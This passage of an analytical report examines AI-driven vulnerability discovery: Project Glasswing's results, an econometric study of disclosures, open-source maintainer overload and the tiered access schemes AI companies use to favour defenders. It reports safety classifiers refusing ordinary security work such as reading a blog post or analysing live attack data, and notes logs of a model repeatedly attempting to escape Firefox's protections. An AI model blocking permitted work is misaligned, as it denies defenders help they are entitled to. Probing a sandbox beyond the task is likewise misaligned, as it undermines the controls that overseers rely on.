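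But d must count only the flaws that defenders have fixed, and finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. Researchers found the PHP flaws two years before anyone fixed them. If both sides find 90% of the flaws and defenders fix only half of theirs, d falls to 0.45 and attackers hold about 50 flaws instead of 9. A tool that doubles the reports a maintainer receives may not raise d if the maintainer was already behind. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

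The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently may also fail, since their findings could overlap more or less than chance would predict. Chauvin suspects that the two sides will find many of the same flaws if they examine the same code with the same AI model, which would help defenders. If each side finds half of the 100 flaws, and defenders find 80% of the ones attackers found, then 10 flaws are known only to attackers, compared with 25 if the searches were independent.

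Attackers can also deliberately look where defenders have not. They already did this with fuzzers, because public reports show which parts of many programs a fuzzer has covered. A defender who uses one popular model and publishes exactly what it has scanned might help attackers choose where to look. If defenders have found only 20% of the attackers' discoveries, the attackers hold 40 flaws.

In Anthropic's N-day tests, Mythos Preview tried 50 times to produce a proof of concept from each of the 18 Firefox fixes, and it succeeded every time for seven of them. This is only indirect evidence that separate searches would find the same flaws, because the model could see from each fix where to look. Two agents exploring a large program from different starting points could easily find different flaws.

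Programs also change, so N does not stay at 100. If programmers add 20 flaws a year and each side finds half of them, attackers gain about five a year indefinitely. If each side finds 90%, attackers gain about two. Murphy and Stone point out that even a security fix can introduce a new flaw, and they cite Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products, and more complex ones, to defend.

Defenders protect users much better if they search new code before releasing it rather than after. Suppose they find 18 of the 20 flaws in a new version. If they find them before release, only two reach users, and attackers have no public fixes from which to learn about the other 18. If they find them after release, every machine that stays on the original version has all 20 flaws, and attackers can study the 18 fixes to learn how to exploit them. The burden on people who update slowly therefore comes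 largely from searching code after its release, and it should ease as more of the search happens earlier. In an early example, Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a very widely used database engine, and fixed it before the code shipped.

Searching for flaws before release does not protect software already in use. A hospital scanner running a twenty-year-old program will become safer only when somebody replaces or isolates it.

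### How many flaws are left?

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding flaws improves software at all. The concern is clearest when software has a great many flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 and that defenders and attackers each independently find 100 of them. On average, only one flaw will be found by both. Fixing all 100 of the defenders' flaws therefore takes away just one that attackers had found, while the published fixes give attackers 100 flaws to study. This leaves anyone slow to update worse off.

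Whether AI overcomes Rescorla's argument depends on whether it can raise p from 1% to about 90%. Chauvin thinks it may already have raised p much of the way. He estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and other methods, "probably found 70-80% of the severe vulnerabilities" in the code it reviewed. He calls this his best guess, says the opposite view is also reasonable, and asks other security experts for their own guesses.

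His first reason is that nobody had searched most of that code for flaws before, so many of the discoveries were easy ones that earlier models had no chance to make. The second is that severe flaws tend to be shallow. An exploit may take great ingenuity, but the mistake behind it is often plain to anyone who reads the right lines with security in mind. If he is right, no future model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did, because less than a third of the severe ones remain.

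Even if the guess is correct, it is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies only to the code the model reviewed. If attackers had the same model and searched independently, and each side found 75% of the flaws, attackers would have about 19 flaws in every 100 that defenders had missed. That is about twice as many as if each side found 10%. Defenders would need the two searches to find mostly the same flaws, or would need to finish their repairs before attackers obtained a comparable model.

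Chauvin also names kinds of flaw that may not be shallow. Some appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, which is very hard to see by reading code. Others are weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols, where he is least sure how much remains to find. He includes most use-after-free flaws as well. Claude Opus 4.7 was much better at exploiting these than at repairing them, so a future model that is good at finding them could initially help attackers more than defenders.

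The supply of flaws is also hard to treat as finite, because what matters is how many of them someone can exploit, and that number can grow while the code stays the same. A stronger model can find a way to exploit a flaw that everybody considered harmless. This happened with PHP, where a new exploit used known flaws, and on a smaller scale with the Windows flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to lead to an exploit. Maintainers would be safer if they also fixed flaws that seem harmless, but they already have more reports than they can handle.

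Researchers could test the optimistic view by having each new model search the same programs again after all the flaws found earlier have been fixed. If the number of severe new flaws falls steeply from one model to the next, the supply of such flaws is probably running out. Researchers would also have to give each model the old reports of flaws that maintainers had set aside as unexploitable, and count how many of those flaws it can exploit.

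## What happened when defenders got a stronger model first?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a stronger model first through Project Glasswing. This ought to help if better search by defenders always leaves attackers with fewer flaws. The public record now shows some of the results. Large companies found and disclosed many more flaws, with no visible delay in fixing them. Open-source projects received reports much faster than they could deal with them, and there is no good evidence yet that attacks have become rarer.

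### Who got the model

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to selected defenders, not the general public. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, got access too. They could use the model to search their own software and open-source code, and many of the partners had already been doing so for several weeks.

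Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Participants could use the free allowance to write patches as well as to search for flaws, but it was worth up to 25 times as much as the money that went to the people who would receive many of the reports.

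About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it moved the members into a new tiered access system.

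In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

### Mosk's comparison

The fullest independent study is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by the economist Thomas Mosk (2026). Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws added between January 2024 and October 2026 to the CVE catalogue, which assigns standard identifiers to publicly disclosed flaws, and another 720 that appeared only in China's national database. Mosk then worked out whose product each flaw was in, who had found it and whether attackers were known to have used it.

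Mosk compared disclosures by 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with those by 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the April launch to six months after. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so the Chinese firms could not get the model. Mosk needed similar firms without access because everybody's AI tools were improving, and a before-and-after count of the Glasswing firms' disclosures could not separate the model's effect from that general improvement.

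The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the favoured firms' disclosures triple while the others' grow by half. The favoured firms have then doubled relative to the others, since 3 / 1.5 = 2. Mosk's version of this, where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms. β then measures the effect of access. Mosk estimated β at 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so disclosures rose by roughly 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month. For high-impact flaws, the estimate was 0.919, a rise of about 150%.

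Mistakes in handling memory, the kind of flaw AI finds most easily, roughly doubled, but so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who is allowed to do something. The extra flaws do not seem to have been old reports that the firms had been saving up, since the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

China also has its own disclosure rules, and if the government had tightened them in April, the favoured firms would have looked better without any real improvement. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46.

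### How much of the rise was due to Mythos?

The doubling is relative to Chinese firms that could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was released publicly in February 2026. When Mosk accounted for Opus 4.6 separately, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to 0.486, or about 63%. This is probably a better estimate of what early access added, although it is less precise.

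Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 other large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% more than the others', and the evidence was weaker. This comparison had to stop in May, before the June expansion, so it missed the months in which disclosures rose most. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got the model in April, which would make the difference look smaller.

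Oracle's case shows how hard it is to find a clean comparison. Oracle was not a launch partner. Before April, it disclosed about 28 flaws a month, but from June to September it averaged more than 700, more than any launch partner. Outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle was using Mythos by then or had found another way to search its code.

Adding Russian companies changed nothing, because the nine in the sample had published only ten flaws in total. Mosk ran a better check by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier. He found no effect then, so the gap between the favoured firms and the Chinese ones had not already been widening.

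### Did the fixes keep up?

Mosk found no slowdown in how quickly the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws after April, relative to other vendors, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries on to vendors and records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. The organisations that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes.

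However, these figures include a flaw only after somebody has fixed and disclosed it. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The two figures cover different groups, so we cannot simply subtract one from the other, but many of the flaws found had clearly not been disclosed. If the firms fixed the easy flaws promptly and delayed the others, fixing would look as fast as ever.

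Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to harden Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the team had started building its own system for AI searches before it got the new model. The system sent agents to look for bugs in particular files and had them write a test that reproduced each one. It then removed duplicates and fed the results into Mozilla's existing process for tracking bugs, fixing them and releasing the fixes. The team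 only had to swap in Mythos Preview when it arrived.

Mozilla also saved time by not writing exploits. It treats certain kinds of crash as dangerous and fixes them without first proving that an attacker could use them. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs to combine flaws to get through them all, so the 271 flaws were not 271 separate ways to break into a computer. Some of those layers held up well. According to the logs, the model repeatedly tried one way of escaping Firefox's protections that an earlier design change had blocked.

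Mozilla concluded that defenders could now win "decisively", because the flaws are finite and Mythos Preview had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. The second point is encouraging, but it does not show how many flaws are left, and Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found them all.

### Reports to volunteers

The open-source side of the project looks much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws rated high or critical, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were already overloaded. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was unconvinced and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures but would not release the details behind them.

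The table compares the May counts for flaws of every severity with later ones. The May counts come from Openwall (2026) and Anthropic, and the later counts come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
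| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch has tripled. The 90-day explanation also no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Unannounced fixes would raise that figure, and some reports need no patch because they were wrong or described something the maintainer does not consider a vulnerability.

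The security firm VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these numbers. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after early September but only 15 fixes. The count of fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which seems to lag behind its dashboard, where the total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found that part of it rested on a misreading. It adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear on the dashboard.

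VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of the reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3% were. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. They later judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

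These examples do not prove that most of the reports are bad. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But a finding can be real and still not be worth a maintainer's time, and about 63% of the reports went to maintainers without that review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

### Why companies could keep pace

A company that searches its own code doesn't need volunteers or private disclosure, and it can take staff off other work. Mozilla already had paid engineers, automated tests and a regular release schedule when the large number of reports arrived, but it still described working long days.

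A volunteer maintainer may have none of this. Mozilla points out that asking a model to find a problem takes little effort, but answering a plausible report is slow, even when the report is wrong. Someone who maintains a library in the evenings has to answer every report, so a faster search only makes the queue longer. It was therefore quite reasonable for some maintainers to ask Anthropic to slow down. This delayed fixes for flaws that attackers might find, but sending more reports would not have produced fixes any sooner.

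One remedy is to do more of the work before contacting the maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The work still has to be done, but by companies that can pay for it. The 99 reports are also few compared with the thousands of candidates that Anthropic has not yet passed on.

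Delay also wastes some of the effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found these flaws first, and an attacker could do the same.

### What outside researchers did

Large companies have long paid outside researchers to find flaws in their products, through programs called bug bounties. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, and they were suddenly competing with company teams that had it.

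Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the trend among the others. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and they were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access.

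The drop is small in absolute terms. Most researchers report very few flaws, so for a researcher who had specialised in these firms, it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Some of the drop may also come from a decline that had already begun in 2025.

Outside reports of flaws to the firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding any in 2024. Mosk does not say how these newcomers worked, but public AI models had made it much easier to start looking for flaws. Meanwhile, the firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm per month to 32.

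Companies have begun to change which bug reports they pay for. Mozilla now requires researchers to supply a simple test that reproduces the flaw, and it gives its own automated tools seven days to find a flaw before an outsider can claim a reward for it. These rules reduce worthless and duplicate reports. They also leave outsiders with the flaws that Mozilla's tools miss, which are likely to be harder to find.

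### Did attackers lose anything?

In Mosk's study, the share of the favoured firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4% before the launch. This is the study's result that sounds best for defenders, but it depends somewhat on the comparison, as the table shows. Changes are in percentage points, with the earlier rate in brackets.

| Share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 other large firms |
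|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | −0.9 (1.4%) | −0.6 (1.6%), could be chance |
| Within three months | −0.8 (1.7%), could be chance | −1.2 (1.9%) |
| On or before the day of disclosure | −0.8 (1.2%) | −0.9 (1.4%) |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because firms disclose more. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms disclose 570 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the share drops to 1.1%.

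Disclosures rose by at least two thirds while the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably, so the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell. Mosk calls this "dilution". He considers the fall suggestive, not established, because only 13 firms had access to the model and exploitation is rare.

Mosk's best estimate for attacks within three months is a fall of about a third, but his margin of error runs from a fall of roughly two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. He writes that the counts rule out a doubling, which is right for attacks within three months, but the margin of error for attacks within one month includes a doubling.

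The probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by 60 to 70%, but the number of these zero-days did not fall. If defenders were taking zero-days away from attackers, the number should have fallen too. Vendors often learn about a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, while a flaw found by scanning code usually has no attack behind it. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

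The number of zero-days exploited at the favoured firms may still fall later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the favoured firms have only about four a month, so half a year is too short to see much. For now, the study shows that the model found many flaws attackers were not using, but not that attackers would have found them.

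Known attacks on the firms' flaws did not rise with disclosures, which eases the fear that so many disclosures would set off a wave of attacks. Public exploit code for those flaws did rise, by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. That explanation may not hold for long, because the count covers only flaws made public by May, and the server that Google found in November was already turning patches into exploits without human help.

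### Fixes that nobody installed

All these figures track fixes only as far as the vendor or maintainer. Mosk could see when a company released a fix but not when anyone installed it, and Anthropic warns that its dashboard can count a flaw as patched even if the patch is not widely used.

Glasswing has so far made things worse for owners who do not install updates. The 13 firms published about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have, or about 2,800 over six months, and attackers can read about all of them.

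## Can AI companies admit defenders and keep attackers out?

Anthropic could pick Glasswing's first members by hand because there were only about fifty of them. Many more people have software to defend, and an AI company that wants to admit them has to judge thousands of strangers, some of whom will be criminals.

### One request from two people

Suppose a bakery takes orders on its website. The site's developer gives the code to an AI model and asks it to find any mistakes that would let a stranger read customers' addresses. A thief who has copied the code asks the same question. The right answer is the same list of mistakes for both, and asking whether the user owns the site doesn't help, because the thief will say yes.

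Companies therefore use several kinds of control together:

- They choose which model to release. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, but Fable has more safeguards.
- They check who the user is, from an identity document or a company's registration.
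- They refuse some requests, either through the model's own training or through a classifier (a separate AI system that screens the traffic).
- They monitor what people do with the model. Anthropic keeps a record of all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

An identity check can confirm that the bakery's developer is a real person with a real employer, but not that the code belongs to the bakery. Monitoring might flag a user who audits fifty unrelated shops in a week, but an honest researcher who collects bug bounties could audit that many too.

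### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort security requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, offer attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5 blocks them.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows.
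- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow most of these but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that is given only the request lacks this information. The company compensates with a "safety margin", deliberately blocking harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones.

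Fable 5 was also meant to withhold flaws that no other widely available model could find, a rule that loosens whenever a competitor releases a better model. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the safety margin but let everyone search source code for flaws. Anthropic therefore no longer tries to tell defenders from attackers when they ask for an audit, and mainly restricts help with exploits and break-ins. That restriction is reasonable, since a maintainer seldom needs a reliable exploit.

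### Three approaches to differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, write that they coined the term "differential access", for access that favours defenders, in a 2025 report, which they wrote with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report proposes three approaches and ties each to how dangerous the model's skills are:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
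|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The skills are modest, or open models already match them | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight |
| Manage Access | The risk is medium or high | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run, and poorer defenders may fall behind |
| Deny by Default | The model would give small groups the abilities of a government, or would make the current disclosure process obsolete | A select few, under close monitoring | Most defenders are unprepared if a rival builds or steals a similar model |

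To choose among them, a developer rates the model from 0 to 6 in each area of security and goes by the highest rating. A model with an apprentice's skill in one area (level 2) and a moderately resourced government's skill in another (level 5) counts as level 5. The developer should also consider how much other people could improve the model's skills with more training or a better scaffold.

The developer then rates the defenders by how securely they can handle the model and how much other people depend on them. These ratings can conflict. A water company may be vital to a city but have nobody who can keep a dangerous tool safe. The report proposes favouring suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others, so the water company benefits without holding the model.

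In April 2026, Glasswing was close to Deny by Default, although it admitted more organisations than "a select few" might suggest. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly managing access in tiers.

### The programmes of late 2026

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April it began expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). In August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. In October Anthropic merged its programmes into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

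| Tier | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the usual request filter, for finding flaws, studying malware and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | Models trained for security work, for researching flaws and testing exploits |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals, and organisations with no default limit on users | Confirming flaws, studying malware and responding to break-ins |
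| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits and carrying out authorised break-in tests |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and payments between banks |

The two OpenAI tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as combining flaws into an exploit. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. Removing the filter made almost no difference because the model's training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Red, completed 95.0%.

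The 2.0% means that a Blue user who needs a full exploit, perhaps to show that a flaw is urgent, will usually have to apply for Red. Blue users are not necessarily refused 98% of the time in ordinary work, because OpenAI selected requests that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs a professional accreditation or other public proof of its work, such as credit for a recently disclosed flaw. Without such proof, a smaller firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document a recent job. An organisation with its own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test. All Red Team members must also run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

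Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant to the top tier. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models. Some uses remain forbidden even in this tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

These checks vet people when they apply, but an attacker may find it easier to steal an approved account than to earn one. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key since September. It also forbids customers from sharing their access with outsiders and makes them liable for claims that result from misuse. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

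GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest Daybreak model, adds protection against a different danger, an agent that goes further than an honest user wanted. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

### Mistakes in both directions

A company cannot simply make its checks stricter. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers.

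| | Attackers admitted | Defenders turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that stop 90% of attackers and 5% of defenders | 10 | 4,995 |
| Checks that stop 99% of attackers and 20% of defenders | 1 | 19,980 |

The stricter checks keep out nine more attackers, but also almost 15,000 more defenders. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attacker can do before the company notices. If the model only helps to confirm known flaws, the looser checks are probably better. If it can break into a power grid, admitting one attacker may do more harm than turning away all those defenders, which is the reason for having tiers.

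The example leaves out that people who are turned away, both attackers and defenders, can switch to an open-weight model. The checks therefore achieve more when the restricted model is much more capable than the open ones. The example also leaves out filters and monitoring, which can stop some of the attackers who get in, but not all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025.

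### What refusals cost

When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to SC Media. These are two people's experiences from the first days after release, but Anthropic itself had said the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reports.

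Anthropic also said that the safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users and every blocked subject, including biology. If 4% of sessions concerned security, Fable could have blocked all of them and stayed under 5%. However, blocked requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which could still help with a good deal of security work.

Defenders who join a programme can still have legitimate requests refused. Before GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI offered vetted researchers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Researchers complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic also warns members of its programme to expect some legitimate requests to be blocked.

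Refusals are most harmful during an attack, when defenders have little time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, said that commercial models refused to analyse live attack material, so it ran an open-weight model itself. Material from a real attack looks malicious, so a filter based on appearance will tend to block it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for a routine application but too slow for a company that already has an intruder. The target for Red Team applications is two weeks, but they are currently taking longer.

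Members also have to let the AI company keep records of their work, unless they have an exemption. A security team's records may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. For now, most customers who use its models through Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join, because Bedrock does not support human review of suspicious requests.

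### Who is left out

Large companies have the paperwork, staff and controlled devices that the higher tiers require. An open-source volunteer can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but needs a paid plan and cannot get either of the higher tiers as an individual. Defense Access would let the volunteer use the model to confirm a flaw in a library but not to develop an exploit for it, even if many companies depend on the library.

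OpenAI and Anthropic both subsidise some defenders who might otherwise miss out. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months for recipients such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. Most of this help is in the form of the companies' own services, so it will do little for a volunteer who mainly lacks time.

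The companies' choices also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that advantage in the security industry used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic sells its own scanning product, so it may have to judge applications from competitors.

Organisations given restricted access can also find it hard to share their results. In May 2026 the US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened its rules to let Glasswing members share important findings outside the programme, according to Quartz (2026).

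Defenders outside the United States depend on the US government, as well as the AI company, for access to American models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of security firms that had been using them. The government exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

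Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country can now lose part of its cyber defence within days, whether or not it is an ally. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others the use of GPS, and Europe built its own system at great expense despite decades of alliance with the United States. Few countries could build their own equivalents of the strongest AI models, because the cost of training them more than doubles every year.

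Some allies have since gained access to AI companies' models. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month with the company's models. The token count does not show how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

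Applicants elsewhere may be refused for reasons they cannot change. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The concern is sensible, since such customers could easily use a defensive tool to attack. But a hospital refused access because of its country still has to defend itself against the same criminals as other hospitals.

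### How wide should the gate be?

Supporters of narrow release can point out that nobody can reliably distinguish attackers from small businesses trying to defend themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos generally. A company can still give access to a few organisations whose software is widely used. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, a small business's customers are safer even if nobody at the business has heard of the model. Glasswing's large firms did disclose many more flaws after they got access, but they had no reason to examine the code that small businesses wrote for themselves.

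OpenAI prefers wide release with graded safeguards because it thinks access should depend on who is using a model, not only on what the model can do. No company could list everyone who maintains important code, so it makes sense to let them apply and to reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous skills. OpenAI can also correct a mistake by closing an account, but only if it notices the misuse in time, and it has to watch many more accounts than it would under a narrow release.

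Releasing a model openly removes the company's control over who can use it. Defenders can run the model on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests, no government can switch it off, and their records stay private, which is roughly what Hugging Face needed. Keeping a skill from defenders also makes little sense when attackers can already download it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as insurance for countries without their own AI industry, although most of the leading ones are Chinese and China could restrict future versions. But a developer cannot take back a release, so open release is easier to defend when a model's skills are already widespread than when it can do something new.

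Anthropic has also tried to give customers a model's findings without direct access to the model. Since August, corporate customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model their own instructions, such as a request for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar effort to build the company's models into security firms' products. This approach suits organisations without AI specialists and removes much of the danger, but the flaws and fixes are still useful to someone who has uploaded another company's code.

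Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting the strongest models for a while, even though this slows progress elsewhere and involves claims about the models that outsiders cannot easily check. But they think the debate about access overlooks the larger problem of building defences while the restrictions last. They compare the restrictions to a lockdown, which buys time for a vaccine but does not replace one. China kept Covid out for about two years, then suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened, because its vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them.

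They therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. Before a hospital adds an AI agent to a network that keeps patients alive, it needs staff who understand the agent and a safe way to test it. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, including replicas of hospital networks for testing the tools.

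Glasswing's backlog of unpatched reports supports their view. But their plan would be slow, and richer companies are trying to hire the engineers it requires. A hospital that gets access this year may wait much longer for someone who can use it.

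## How long a head start do defenders need, and how long can it last?

Keeping a strong model from attackers helps only if defenders use the time to get fixes onto people's machines. A company deciding how long to hold a model back has to compare how long repairs take with how long it will be before attackers get an equally good model elsewhere. Both are uncertain, but since July 2026 researchers have published estimates of each.

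### A race in weekly rounds

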